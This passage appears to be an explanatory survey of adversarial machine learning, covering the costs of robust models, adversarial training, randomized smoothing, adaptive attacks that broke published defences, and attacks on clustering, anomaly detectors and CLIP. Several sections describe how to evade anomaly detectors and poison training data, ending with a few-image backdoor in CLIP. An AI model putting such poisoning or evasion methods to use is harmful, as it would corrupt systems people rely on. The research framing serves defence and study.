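Raff and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 28 companies in 11 industries, of which only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models. They also cite two later studies, from 2021 and 2022, as evidence that most practitioners know nothing about adversarial machine learning. A sample of 28 is too small to give a reliable rate for industry, and a lack of preparation does not show that attacks are rare, because a company that has never considered such attacks may not notice one.

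Public records of incidents contain few confirmed attacks of the kind researchers study. Raff and colleagues started with the case studies in MITRE's ATLAS collection and added well-known research that claimed to be realistic. After excluding poorly documented cases and attacks that people carried out without machine learning, such as the manipulation of Microsoft's Tay, they had eight cases left.

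Three of the eight were academic demonstrations, in which researchers copied a translation model, hid from face recognition with a patterned patch on a hat, and fooled a voice-recognition system. In three more, outsiders found and disclosed a weakness. These were the Cylance attack, a similar evasion of Proofpoint's spam filter, and an exposed server that held a face-recognition company's code and training data. The seventh was Google's 2011 accusation that Microsoft's search engine was copying its results, which required no machine learning. Only the eighth, the tax fraud, was a confirmed crime with a known loss, and stronger identity checks would have defended against it better than a more robust model.

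This is weak evidence about how often attacks occur, because companies have reasons to keep successful attacks quiet. It is better evidence about what attackers choose to do. Malware authors can disguise their programs with standard packing tools instead of computing adversarial examples. Someone with enough access to alter a medical scan undetected could more easily alter the patient's record. Apruzzese and colleagues drew attention to this gap between research and practice in a 2023 paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. According to Raff and colleagues, the paper urges researchers to consider what an attack costs the attacker.

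Attackers also do worse when they know less about the model. Raff and colleagues cite an experiment in which attacks succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time when the attacker had imperfect knowledge of the model, and 100 per cent of the time when the attacker had complete knowledge. A 33 per cent success rate is still dangerous if the attacker can try several times, because each attempt raises the chance that at least one succeeds.

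Raff and colleagues conclude that many threats do not justify the cost of a robust model. They estimate that training one can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation, and it usually makes more ordinary errors. Their simplest calculation leaves out training costs. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Suppose every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model handles attacks as well as other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

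z = A · p

If the standard model is 95 per cent accurate and attacks make up 1 per cent of inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05 per cent accurate to be worth using.

The assumption that the robust model handles attacks as well as ordinary inputs is too favourable to it. Song and colleagues' most robust CIFAR10 model was right on 87.25 per cent of unaltered images but only 46.61 per cent of attacked ones, while the ordinary model was right on 95.01 per cent of unaltered images and no attacked ones. At those rates, attacks would have to make up about 14 per cent of inputs before the robust model made fewer errors overall. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of other models in which the threshold for one robust model was 7.1 per cent and a second robust model was never the best choice. Few businesses are likely to face attacks that often.

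However, some errors usually do more harm than others. Raff and colleagues note that a bank can often recover a loan it approved by mistake, whereas a fraudster may have moved the money abroad. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold for the CIFAR10 models falls from about 14 per cent to 1.6 per cent. The case against robust models therefore depends heavily on how often attacks occur and how much harm they do relative to ordinary errors, neither of which most companies have measured. Raff and colleagues also classify attacks as realistic or unrealistic, using values they assigned partly by their own judgement.

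They do recommend that some organisations consider robust models. These include governments, which face other states with enormous resources, and banks, where a successful attack pays well. Companies that supply models to many customers are also at risk, because an attacker who compromises one supplier can reach all of its customers. They suggest that other companies include robustness in their long-term plans. As a company secures the rest of its system, attacking the model may become the easiest option left, and automated tools could make such attacks easier still.

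## Classifiers under noise, new conditions and attack

An organisation that needs a robust model has to find out how much robustness it can get and what it must give up to get it. Researchers can answer this best for supervised image classification, because they can count errors against known labels and have tried hundreds of defences on the same few image datasets. One of these, CIFAR10, consists of colour photographs 32 pixels wide and high, in ten classes such as horse and frog. Another, ImageNet, has larger photographs, which models usually have to sort into 1,000 classes.

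### Training on the worst change

In adversarial training, a network learns from images that an attack has altered to fool that same network. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as one formula:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, δ for a change to the image x, and S for the set of permitted changes, such as those that move each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. The expectation is the worst-case measure R₄, which adversarial training tries to minimise.

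The inner maximum is an attack. For each training image, the program picks a random starting point within the permitted range and repeats this step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f_θ(xₜ), y)) ]

Each step is a small fast-gradient-sign move of size α. The operation Π then moves any value that is too far from the original back to the edge of the permitted range. Researchers call this search projected gradient descent, or PGD, although here it increases the loss. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, in which the program computes the gradient of the loss at the altered image and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Because the weights keep changing, the program has to search again each time the same image comes up.

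PGD may miss the true maximum, because the loss has many separate peaks around each image and the search may stop at a low one. A low result therefore doesn't rule out a permitted change that would do much harm on those images. To check how much the peaks differ, Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks they found were far apart but almost equally high, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would find much higher ones. This is good evidence that PGD is a strong gradient-based attack, but a rare higher peak could still exist, and an attack that works differently might find it.

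Their best network for handwritten digits classified more than 89 per cent of images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR10, accuracy was 46 per cent under the strongest attacks and 64 per cent when the attacker could not see the network and had to compute the changes to the images on another one.

Adversarial training takes far more computation than ordinary training. If the search takes ten steps, the program computes ten gradients before the one that updates the weights, so each update takes about eleven times as much computation as usual. Mądry and colleagues also found that robust networks have to be much larger, because a boundary that stays away from every image can be far more complicated than one that only separates the classes. This widens the gap in computation even further, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes. Accuracy on unaltered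 images usually falls too, as it did for the CIFAR10 models that Song and colleagues tested for privacy leaks.

According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the protection from adversarial training also does not transfer from one threat model to another. A network that has learned to withstand faint changes to every pixel may still fail when someone puts a sticker on a road sign.

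### Certificates from random noise

A certificate proves that no change up to a stated size can alter a model's answer for a given input. This is stronger evidence than a failed attack, since a different attack might succeed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that exact methods, which determine whether a harmful change exists, had not scaled beyond moderate-sized networks. Other methods that analysed a network's interior could handle larger networks by sometimes leaving a safe image uncertified, but were also impractical for ImageNet.

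Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by treating the network as a black box. It builds a new classifier g from any classifier f:

g(x) = the class that f gives most often to x + noise

The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for each value in the image. Suppose f gives noisy copies of x the most common class with probability at least p_A, and any other class with probability at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g's answer then stays the same for every change shorter than

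R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With two classes, the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5 and f labels 99 per cent of noisy copies the same way, the certificate covers changes up to a length of 1.16. At 90 per cent, it covers changes only up to 0.64.

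To see why this works, picture the noisy copies as a cloud around the image. When an attacker adds δ to the image, the whole cloud shifts by δ. Cohen and colleagues looked for the classifier that would suffer most from this shift among all those that get 99 per cent of the original cloud right. It has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, with the last 1 per cent of the cloud beyond it. For this classifier, the correct share falls to

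Φ( 2.33 − |δ|/σ )

where |δ| is the length of the change. The share reaches one half when |δ| is 2.33σ. Any other classifier that starts at 99 per cent keeps its majority at least that far, so the proof needs no assumptions about how f works. Nor can anyone prove a larger radius from the two probabilities alone, since f might be the flat classifier.

The ImageNet results show the loss of accuracy. In each row, Cohen and colleagues chose the noise level that worked best for that length.

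| Length of change | Correct on unaltered images | Provably correct despite any change of that length | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

A change of length 1 could alter one pixel by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. More noise makes it possible to certify robustness to larger changes but obscures more of the picture given to f.

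The method also takes extra computation each time someone uses the model. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the program has to estimate it by classifying many noisy copies of each image. The certificate therefore holds only with high probability, and the number of copies limits its length. If f gives all of 1,000 copies the same label, then p_A is at least 0.9931 with 99.9 per cent confidence, which certifies a length of 1.23 when σ is 0.5. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the length is 1.91, an increase of about 55 per cent for a hundred times as much computation.

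A certificate of this kind covers a ball around the image, which contains all changes up to a certain length. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes both attempts to certify other shapes by changing the noise and a series of negative results about smoothing. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that certified lengths are typically smaller than imperceptible changes, so the ball often leaves out changes that people would not notice. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites a "Shadow Attack" on certified defences. Such an attack can succeed without refuting a valid proof, by using changes that the proof doesn't cover.

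### How adaptive attacks overturned published defences

Most published defences came with no proof. Their inventors ran known attacks, saw them fail and reported high robustness. Carlini and Wagner showed early on that such tests were weak evidence, by using adaptive attacks to evade all ten detectors they examined.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Their inventors had claimed that the defences worked even against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the errors the attacker was looking for.

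A defence can obscure the gradients an attacker needs in three ways. It shatters gradients if it includes a step with no useful slope. For example, if a program rounds every colour value before classifying the image, a tiny change usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can compute the gradient as if the rounding step were absent, then try the resulting image on the real system. A defence with stochastic gradients changes the image or the network at random, so the gradient points in a different direction each time. The attacker can average it over many runs. Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence passes the image through a network repeatedly, because the gradient is a product of many factors. The attacker then has to find a way round the repetition.

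By 2020, researchers knew that they should test their defences with adaptive attacks, but defences tested this way could still fail. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences from major conferences, even though the inventors had attempted adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each one must be tuned to a particular defence. This tuning takes effort, and inventors have little incentive to show that their own defences fail.

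Some quick checks can give good evidence that a defence is bad, but only weak evidence that it works. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested several failed ImageNet defences, including image compression and random resizing, on pictures with Gaussian noise. A defence that moves errors further from the original images usually also makes the network more accurate in noise, but none of these did. Researchers also look for five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, such as a one-step attack that works better than a many-step one. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that some cases of gradient obfuscation show none of the usual signs.

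Adversarial training held up much better. Ford and colleagues wrote in 2019 that, of hundreds of papers on defences, they knew of only one, by Mądry and colleagues, whose robustness figures a third party had confirmed.

### What more data and computing power can do

Since Mądry and colleagues reached 46 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR10 in 2017, researchers have tried larger networks, longer training and extra training pictures from image generators. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) fitted formulas that predict robustness from these factors, including the quality of the generated pictures. The formulas can help a developer divide a budget between data and network size, or find a smaller, faster network that is robust enough.

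Even with unlimited CIFAR10 data, matching human performance through scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. This forecast extrapolates far beyond any model yet trained and assumes that training methods stay the same. But it suggests that developers will need better methods as well as bigger computers, even for images 32 pixels wide.

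In a small study for the same paper, people also fell short of a perfect score, correctly labelling about 90 per cent of pictures altered by AutoAttack, a standard collection of automated attacks. The attack had changed the remaining 10 per cent so much that their original labels no longer fitted. For example, people did not think that one picture labelled "horse" still showed a horse. A model could get a perfect score on such a test only by repeating these wrong labels, so the highest sensible score is about 90 per cent.

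Benchmark scores also tend to overstate robustness. If Tramèr and colleagues are right that the best attacks must be tuned by hand, accuracy under AutoAttack is only an upper limit on accuracy against a determined attacker. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, from May 2026, still finds no defence that satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness for deployed systems that handle both text and images.

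More data helps partly because robustness around the training images may not carry over to new ones. Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise. It correctly classified 99.9 per cent of the noisy training images, but only 77.5 per cent of new images with the same noise. Song and colleagues found a similar gap for adversarial changes. With a larger training set, fewer new images are far from every training image.

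### From errors in noise to errors nearby

Randomised smoothing turns robustness to random noise into robustness to changes chosen by an attacker, so the two must be connected. Ford and colleagues studied what a classifier's errors under random noise imply about how little an attacker needs to change an input to cause an error.

Take an image that the model classifies correctly and suppose that the boundary of the wrong class is flat, at a distance d from the image. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, since movement parallel to the boundary never crosses it. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ. The model errs when this number exceeds d, so the error rate μ is

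μ = Φ( −d/σ )

and therefore

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

If σ is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the error rate is 1 per cent, the nearest error is about 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 away, since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33.

The noise itself is much longer, typically σ√n for an image with n values. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 values, so the typical length is 5.54, more than 20 times the distance to the nearest error. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the typical length is about 39, roughly 170 times that distance. The formula for d doesn't include n, so the ratio grows with the square root of n, as Fawzi and colleagues had found.

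Changing about 3,500 of the 150,528 values by a single step out of 255 also gives a length of 0.23. A model can therefore classify 99 per cent of visibly noisy copies correctly and still misclassify a copy that nobody could tell from the original.

According to the formula, moving the nearest error out to 0.5 with the same noise would require an error rate below 3 in 10 million. A test on 1,000 noisy copies could not confirm a rate that low, because it would usually find no errors even if the rate were 1 in 100,000.

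This is the two-class smoothing formula again, with the error rate μ in place of 1 − p_A. Cohen and colleagues use it to show how far an input can move without changing the smoothed classifier's prediction, whatever the shape of f's boundary. Ford and colleagues use it to predict the distance to f's nearest error if the boundary is flat. In that case, f and its smoothed version are identical, and an error lies just beyond the certified distance.

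Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the prediction on several CIFAR10 and ImageNet models. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1 per cent error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. The adversarially trained CIFAR10 model deviated most, with errors further away than predicted. The search stopped at a distance of 1, so the agreement was tested only for small changes.

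Individual images can also differ from the average. For a photograph of a panda, Ford and colleagues predicted that the nearest point the model would classify as a miniature poodle lay 0.246 away, and PGD found one at 0.189. But when they allowed the attack to produce any wrong class, it found an error only 0.024 away.

### When the boundary is not flat

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show that the boundary near an image can be flat in one cross-section and highly curved in another. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from 1975, applies to every shape. If a model errs on a share μ of the noisy copies, with μ below one half, then

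median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

The two sides of the inequality are equal when the boundary is flat, and no other shape keeps the errors further from the typical noisy copy. At σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, at least half of the noisy copies are therefore within 0.23 of an error, whatever the network.

However, the theorem limits the distance to the nearest error only for noisy images, not for the clean image. A classifier could label a CIFAR10 picture correctly within a distance of 5.71 and wrongly everywhere beyond. The noise has a typical length of 5.54 and varies only slightly, so about 1 per cent of noisy copies would fall outside this sphere. The typical copy would be about 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean picture would be 5.71 from one. The evidence that errors in noise imply errors near clean images therefore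 comes from the experiments.

Ford and colleagues found an exception among real models. The adversarially trained digit classifier by Mądry and colleagues withstands small adversarial changes but handles noise no better than it did without that training. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a decision boundary that is far from flat.

Gaussian noise is only one kind of natural change. Ford and colleagues used a benchmark with 15 common corruptions, including blur, fog and low contrast, at five levels of severity. On CIFAR10, both adversarial training and training on noisy images raised average accuracy. Adversarial training helped most with blur. But at the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained model was only 55.3 per cent accurate, compared with 85.7 per cent for the ordinary model. Training on noise also had mixed effects on ImageNet, raising accuracy in Gaussian noise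 from 40.3 to 67.5 per cent but lowering it in fog from 60.0 to 54.0 per cent.

Saving noisy pictures as compressed files can lower a classifier's accuracy. The ImageNet model trained on noise got 57 per cent of very noisy pictures right when the program added the noise directly, but 10 per cent on the benchmark's published version of the same test, which stores the pictures as JPEG files. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions, and nobody chose the compression to fool the model.

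Ford and colleagues conclude that researchers studying adversarial robustness and those studying natural robustness are working on essentially the same problem. Their evidence supports this well for small changes and Gaussian noise, and moderately well for blur. The losses in fog and low contrast show that the conclusion is too broad.

### Photographs that nobody altered

All the changes so far modify existing pictures, but a model in use faces new photographs of different objects, from different places and cameras. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested whether robustness to modified pictures carries over to new photographs. They ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including several collections of unmodified photographs. One collection, ImageNetV2, is another team's attempt to reproduce the original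 ImageNet test set. People do about equally well on both test sets, but every ordinarily trained model did worse on ImageNetV2.

Models that are more accurate on the original test also tend to be more accurate on new photographs. Taori and colleagues therefore used effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the new photographs beyond what its accuracy on the original test predicts. For ImageNetV2, the predictions come from 78 models with ordinary training, whose accuracies on the two tests lie almost perfectly on one curve.

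Models that did unusually well under attack did not tend to lie above this curve, as they would if adversarial and natural robustness went together. Across the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of −0.05 with robustness to attack and 0.24 with robustness to corruptions such as noise and blur. The attacks were limited to changes of 2 steps out of 255 in each pixel value or to perturbations with a total length of 0.5, so the result concerns small perturbations, which most defences are designed to resist.

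Results on video were more mixed. Taori and colleagues counted a model as correct on a video frame only if it also classified the neighbouring frames correctly. Like R₄, this is a worst-case test, but it uses unaltered pictures that look much alike. On two video collections, adversarially trained models scored on average 6.7 and 4.9 percentage points above the level expected from their ordinary accuracy. But adversarial training had lowered that ordinary accuracy so much that, on the worst frames, these models were still less accurate than the same type of network trained without it, by an average of 8.5 and 0.7 points.

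Another collection, ImageNet-R, contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. One adversarially trained model scored 22.7 points higher than expected on it and was 5.7 points more accurate than its normally trained counterpart. So adversarial training can help with some natural shifts, but a model's accuracy under attack is a poor predictor of which ones.

Training on much more data helped most consistently across the collections, but the gains were small and unreliable. The best result on ImageNetV2 came from a model trained on 300 million extra images, which cut the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another network trained on the same images was slightly less robust than expected. Making the standard training set up to 32 times smaller lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, so variety may matter more than quantity. These figures predate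 models pretrained on large numbers of captioned images from the web.

### Adversarial training and misleading backgrounds

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that adversarial training can do harm by making a model rely more on spurious features. These are clues that accompany the right answer in the training data but do not determine it, such as the space above the patients' shoulders in the Covid-19 X-rays. Their claim goes further than a lack of correlation, which could mean only that adversarial robustness is irrelevant to new photographs.

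Their theory concerns a linear model that predicts a number y from inputs x with weights θ. The worst squared error an attacker can cause is

( |y − θ·x| + ε‖θ‖ )²

where ε is the attacker's budget and ‖θ‖ measures the size of the weights. If the budget limits the total length of the change, ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector. If it limits the change to each input separately, ‖θ‖ is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

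Suppose a core feature c determines y exactly, and a spurious feature s equals c throughout the training data. One model uses only c, with a weight of 1, and another gives c and s weights of ½ each. Both make the same predictions on the training data. But an attacker who can move the inputs by a Euclidean distance of ε can shift the first model's prediction by ε and the second's by only 0.71ε, because the attacker must split the change between two inputs. Adversarial training therefore favors the second model, even though it makes errors on new data where s no longer equals c, while the first model remains exact.

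If the budget applies to each input separately, both predictions can shift by ε, and using the spurious feature brings no advantage unless it has a larger scale than the core feature. If s is always three times c, a weight of ⅙ on s contributes as much to the prediction as a weight of ½ on c, and the attacker can shift the prediction that uses both features by only 0.67ε. Moayeri and colleagues derive these effects for features that occupy separate inputs, but in a photograph, core and spurious features may be mixed in the same pixels.

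A test of the theory on images compared 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks with ordinary ones. Half were trained against changes limited in overall size, and half against changes limited at each pixel value. On images corrupted by noise, blur and the like, the adversarially trained networks lost about the same fraction of their accuracy as the ordinary ones. They lost a larger fraction on ObjectNet, a set of photographs people took of household objects in their own homes, from unusual angles and against new backgrounds.

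Moayeri and colleagues isolated the effect of the background by using pictures in which each object appears either on a background from another picture of the same class or on a random one. An ordinary ResNet-50, a common type of image network, lost 9.7 per cent of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random. A ResNet-50 trained against changes of length up to 5 lost 18.9 per cent. Nine of the ten networks trained with a limit on length lost more accuracy than the ordinary ones, as did five of the ten trained with a limit on each value. This matches the theory's prediction that the effect depends on how one measures the attack. The loss also tended to grow with the size of the attacks used in training, so a network trained against very small changes may suffer little.

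Many of these test pictures are cut-and-paste composites, which could exaggerate the role of backgrounds. The gains that Taori and colleagues report on paintings and sculptures also complicate the account, since such pictures presumably often have unusual backgrounds too. But ObjectNet's photographs are real, and they support the main claim that adversarial training can make a model worse in new surroundings, even after allowing for its lower accuracy in familiar ones.

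Spurious features can protect a model from attack. Moayeri and colleagues gave CIFAR10 pictures a slight tint, red for most pictures in five of the classes and green for most in the other five. Networks trained with a stronger link between tint and class were more accurate under attack, as long as the test pictures kept the same link. A model can therefore score well under attack partly because it relies on a spurious feature that will be missing once the model is deployed.

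### Why the nearest error is not always the likeliest

Adversarial distance can also mislead people about a single decision. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, consider an insurer whose model rejects an applicant. If the applicant objects, the insurer may want to show that slightly different data would not have changed the decision. One proposed measure is the adversarial distance, which is the distance to the nearest input that would change the decision. They argue that this measure is not valid for natural errors, because it ignores how likely those errors are to shift the data toward that input.

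A hypothetical model predicts fog at an airport from temperature and humidity. On Monday, a temperature change of 1 unit would reverse its prediction, and the thermometer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.25 units. On Tuesday, a humidity change of 2 units would reverse it, and the humidity sensor's errors have a standard deviation of 2 units. Sensor error would reverse Monday's prediction about 3 times in 100,000 and Tuesday's about 16 times in 100, even though Tuesday's prediction is twice as robust when measured by the size of the change needed to reverse it.

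Ford and colleagues' formula links adversarial distance to error rate by assuming equal noise in every direction and a flat boundary. When both assumptions hold, ranking predictions by distance also ranks them by how often noise will reverse them. Sensor faults, typing mistakes and weather rarely add equal noise in every direction, so the ranking can fail even when the distance measurements are perfect.

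Scher and Trügler instead ask the user to describe the errors that could occur in practice for each input, then draw random samples of those errors and count how often the prediction changes. The insurer could send the least stable decisions to a member of staff. They tried the method on small data sets, including one for fog at an airport. The method measures only stability, not correctness, and its result depends on how accurately the user describes the errors. It also needs too many samples for inputs with many dimensions, such as photographs.

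## Unsupervised and self-supervised learning on untrusted data

Researchers measure an image classifier's error rate against labels that somebody has checked. Unsupervised learning has no such labels to define a wrong answer, so they need another way to tell whether a system is robust or whether an attack on it has worked. They can change a few data points and check whether a clustering algorithm still produces the same clusters. They can insert known anomalies into the data and count how many an anomaly detector flags. They can also build another system on a pretrained model and measure how well that system performs.

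Unlabelled data are also an easy target for poisoning, because nobody has to read them before training.

### How much bad data an estimate can take

Suppose a thermometer takes 100 readings. Ninety-nine are 10 degrees, and one, caused by a loose wire, is 1,000. The mean is 19.9, but the median, or middle value, is 10. If the faulty reading were a million, the mean would rise to about 10,010 and the median would still be 10.

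In robust statistics, the breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of the data that someone would have to corrupt to move the estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean of 100 readings it is 1 per cent, and it shrinks towards zero as the number of readings grows, while for the median it is about 50 per cent. No estimate of this kind can do better, because nobody could tell a corrupted majority from a clean one.

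The same guarantee covers both accidents, such as a loose wire, and deliberate attacks. It holds whatever values the corrupted readings take, as long as their number stays below the limit.

Below the limit, an attacker can still move the median a little. Suppose the honest readings vary, and the attacker adds enough very high readings to make up a share ε of the total. The new median is the value that exceeds this share of the honest readings:

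0.5 / (1 − ε)

If an attacker supplies 10 per cent of the readings (ε = 0.1) and makes them all very high, the median rises to the value that 55.6 per cent of the honest readings fall below. For normally distributed honest readings, that is a shift of 0.14 standard deviations, and it grows to 0.97 when the attacker supplies 40 per cent. Random faults that are as likely to be low as high would leave the median roughly where it was. The median has the same breakdown point for accidents and attacks, but an attack usually does more harm below it. An attacker may also be able to exceed it, for instance by opening enough false accounts to supply most of the data.

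### Clusters joined by a few points

An attacker can make some clustering methods fail by adding only a few points. *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (Biggio, Pillai and colleagues, 2013) describes two attacks on single-linkage clustering. The poisoning attack adds points to spoil the clusters as a whole, while the obfuscation attack hides the attacker's own points inside a cluster of other data.

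Single linkage starts with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two nearest clusters. It measures the distance between two clusters by their closest pair of points. The user chooses the distance at which merging stops.

Suppose a mail provider's messages form two dense clusters, a fraud campaign and a bank's newsletter. The clusters' closest members are 10 units apart, and the provider merges clusters whose closest members are at most 2 units apart. The fraudster sends four messages that mix the two styles, placed 2, 4, 6 and 8 units from the fraud cluster on the way to the newsletter cluster. Every gap is now 2 units, so the two clusters merge. Four messages are enough however large the clusters are, so the share of the data the attacker needs can be close to zero.

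The provider could stop merging clusters more than 1.5 units apart, but the fraudster could then send nine messages 1 unit apart. A lower limit could also split clusters of honest messages. Stray messages could form such a bridge by chance, though they are unlikely to line up so neatly.

Biggio and colleagues assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge of the system. *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* (2020) removes this assumption by using a genetic algorithm to alter existing data points and improve the alterations over successive generations. *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms* (2019) measures success by "spill-over", in which altering one point moves other, unaltered points into a different cluster. This measure requires no labels, but it compares the result with the original clusters, so a change that improved them would also count as damage.

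### Anomaly detectors that learn from the attacker

An anomaly detector learns what is normal and flags everything else. *Robust PCA for Anomaly Detection in Cyber Networks* (2018) describes a classic design for computer networks. The design uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions in which the data vary most. Normal traffic lies close to these directions, and the detector flags whatever lies far from them. PCA minimises squared errors, so, like the mean, it is sensitive to outliers.

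Take a network with two measurements. Normal readings have a standard deviation of 10 on the first and 1 on the second. If PCA keeps one direction, it treats changes in the first measurement as normal and flags large values of the second. An attacker who plans to cause such a value later arranges for 1 per cent of the training readings to be 120 or −120 on the second measurement and zero on the first. The variance of the first measurement is still about 99, but that of the second becomes

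0.99 × 1² + 0.01 × 120² ≈ 145

PCA now picks the second measurement as the direction of normal variation. The detector then misses the attack and flags ordinary changes in the first measurement.

One robust version of PCA measures the spread in each direction by the median distance from the centre. The attacker's 1 per cent hardly affects that median, so the detector keeps the right direction. Rubinstein and colleagues tested such a method in *ANTIDOTE* (2009), a study of traffic in large networks. Their attacker sends extra traffic while the detector is learning, sometimes increasing it so slowly over several weeks that no single week stands out. The poisoning distorted ordinary PCA significantly but had little effect on the robust version.

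Robust PCA can handle a certain percentage of outliers and small random noise in the rest of the data, but an adversary who can alter every record can exceed that percentage. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning* (Li, Lai and Cui, 2019) studies how such an adversary would modify the data set to turn the learned directions as far as possible from the original ones.

Detectors that keep learning while in use also have a limit. *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022) reports an analysis by Kloft and Laskov of a detector that flags anything too far from the centre of normal traffic. An attacker who controls more than a certain share of the traffic can push the centre towards the point they want the detector to accept.

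A simplified model shows where such a threshold comes from. Suppose the detector accepts anything within a distance r of its centre and moves the centre slightly towards each accepted point. The attacker, who controls a share ν of the traffic, always sends points at the edge of the accepted region. Honest traffic pulls the centre back towards its original position. The two pulls balance when the centre has moved by

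r · ν / (1 − ν)

To get a point at a distance of 1.5r accepted, the attacker has to move the centre by 0.5r, which requires controlling a third of the traffic. An attacker who controls 10 per cent can move the centre by only 0.11r, however long the attack continues.

Attackers can also evade an anomaly detector without altering its training data. Some detectors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, and flag any input that it rebuilds badly. *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* reports that the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent (PGD), two attacks developed against classifiers, also work on these detectors. Common defences for classifiers are much less effective for these detectors.

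### Why CLIP copes with new photographs

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns from pictures and captions collected from the web. One network, f, turns each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and another, g, does the same for each caption. Training makes the embeddings of matching pairs similar and those of mismatched pairs dissimilar, a method called contrastive learning. To classify a photograph x, the user writes a description tᵢ of each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the class with the largest value of

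g(tᵢ) · f(x)

Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the task.

The ImageNet models in the previous section lost accuracy on new photographs, and little that researchers tried restored it. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) describes CLIP as the first technique to show significant effective robustness on ImageNetV2. CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so the cause of its robustness was unclear.

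*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested possible explanations for CLIP's large robustness gains separately and ruled out training set size, the use of language and the contrastive loss. Changing the source of the images from ImageNet to YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs from the internet, substantially affected robustness. This suggests that language helps mainly because captions make it easy to assemble a varied training set.

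*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause an open question. It cited other work from 2022 that found captions useful in their own right, provided the data set is large and the captions are descriptive and consistent. It also noted that other ways of training on pictures and text produce strong robustness, which is further evidence against a special role for the contrastive loss. Both views hold that the choice of data matters, and they differ mostly on how much the captions add.

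### A backdoor from 300 pictures

Carlini and Terzis also tested what an attacker could do by adding pictures to such a collection. They trained CLIP models on 3 million captioned pictures, some of which they had poisoned.

Their simplest attack makes the model misclassify one particular picture. The attacker adds copies of it with captions that mention the wrong class, such as "basketball". With three poisoned pairs among the 3 million, the model chose the attacker's class from 1,000 options about 40 per cent of the time. Automatically removing duplicates would not stop this, because the attacker can make each copy different with a little random noise.

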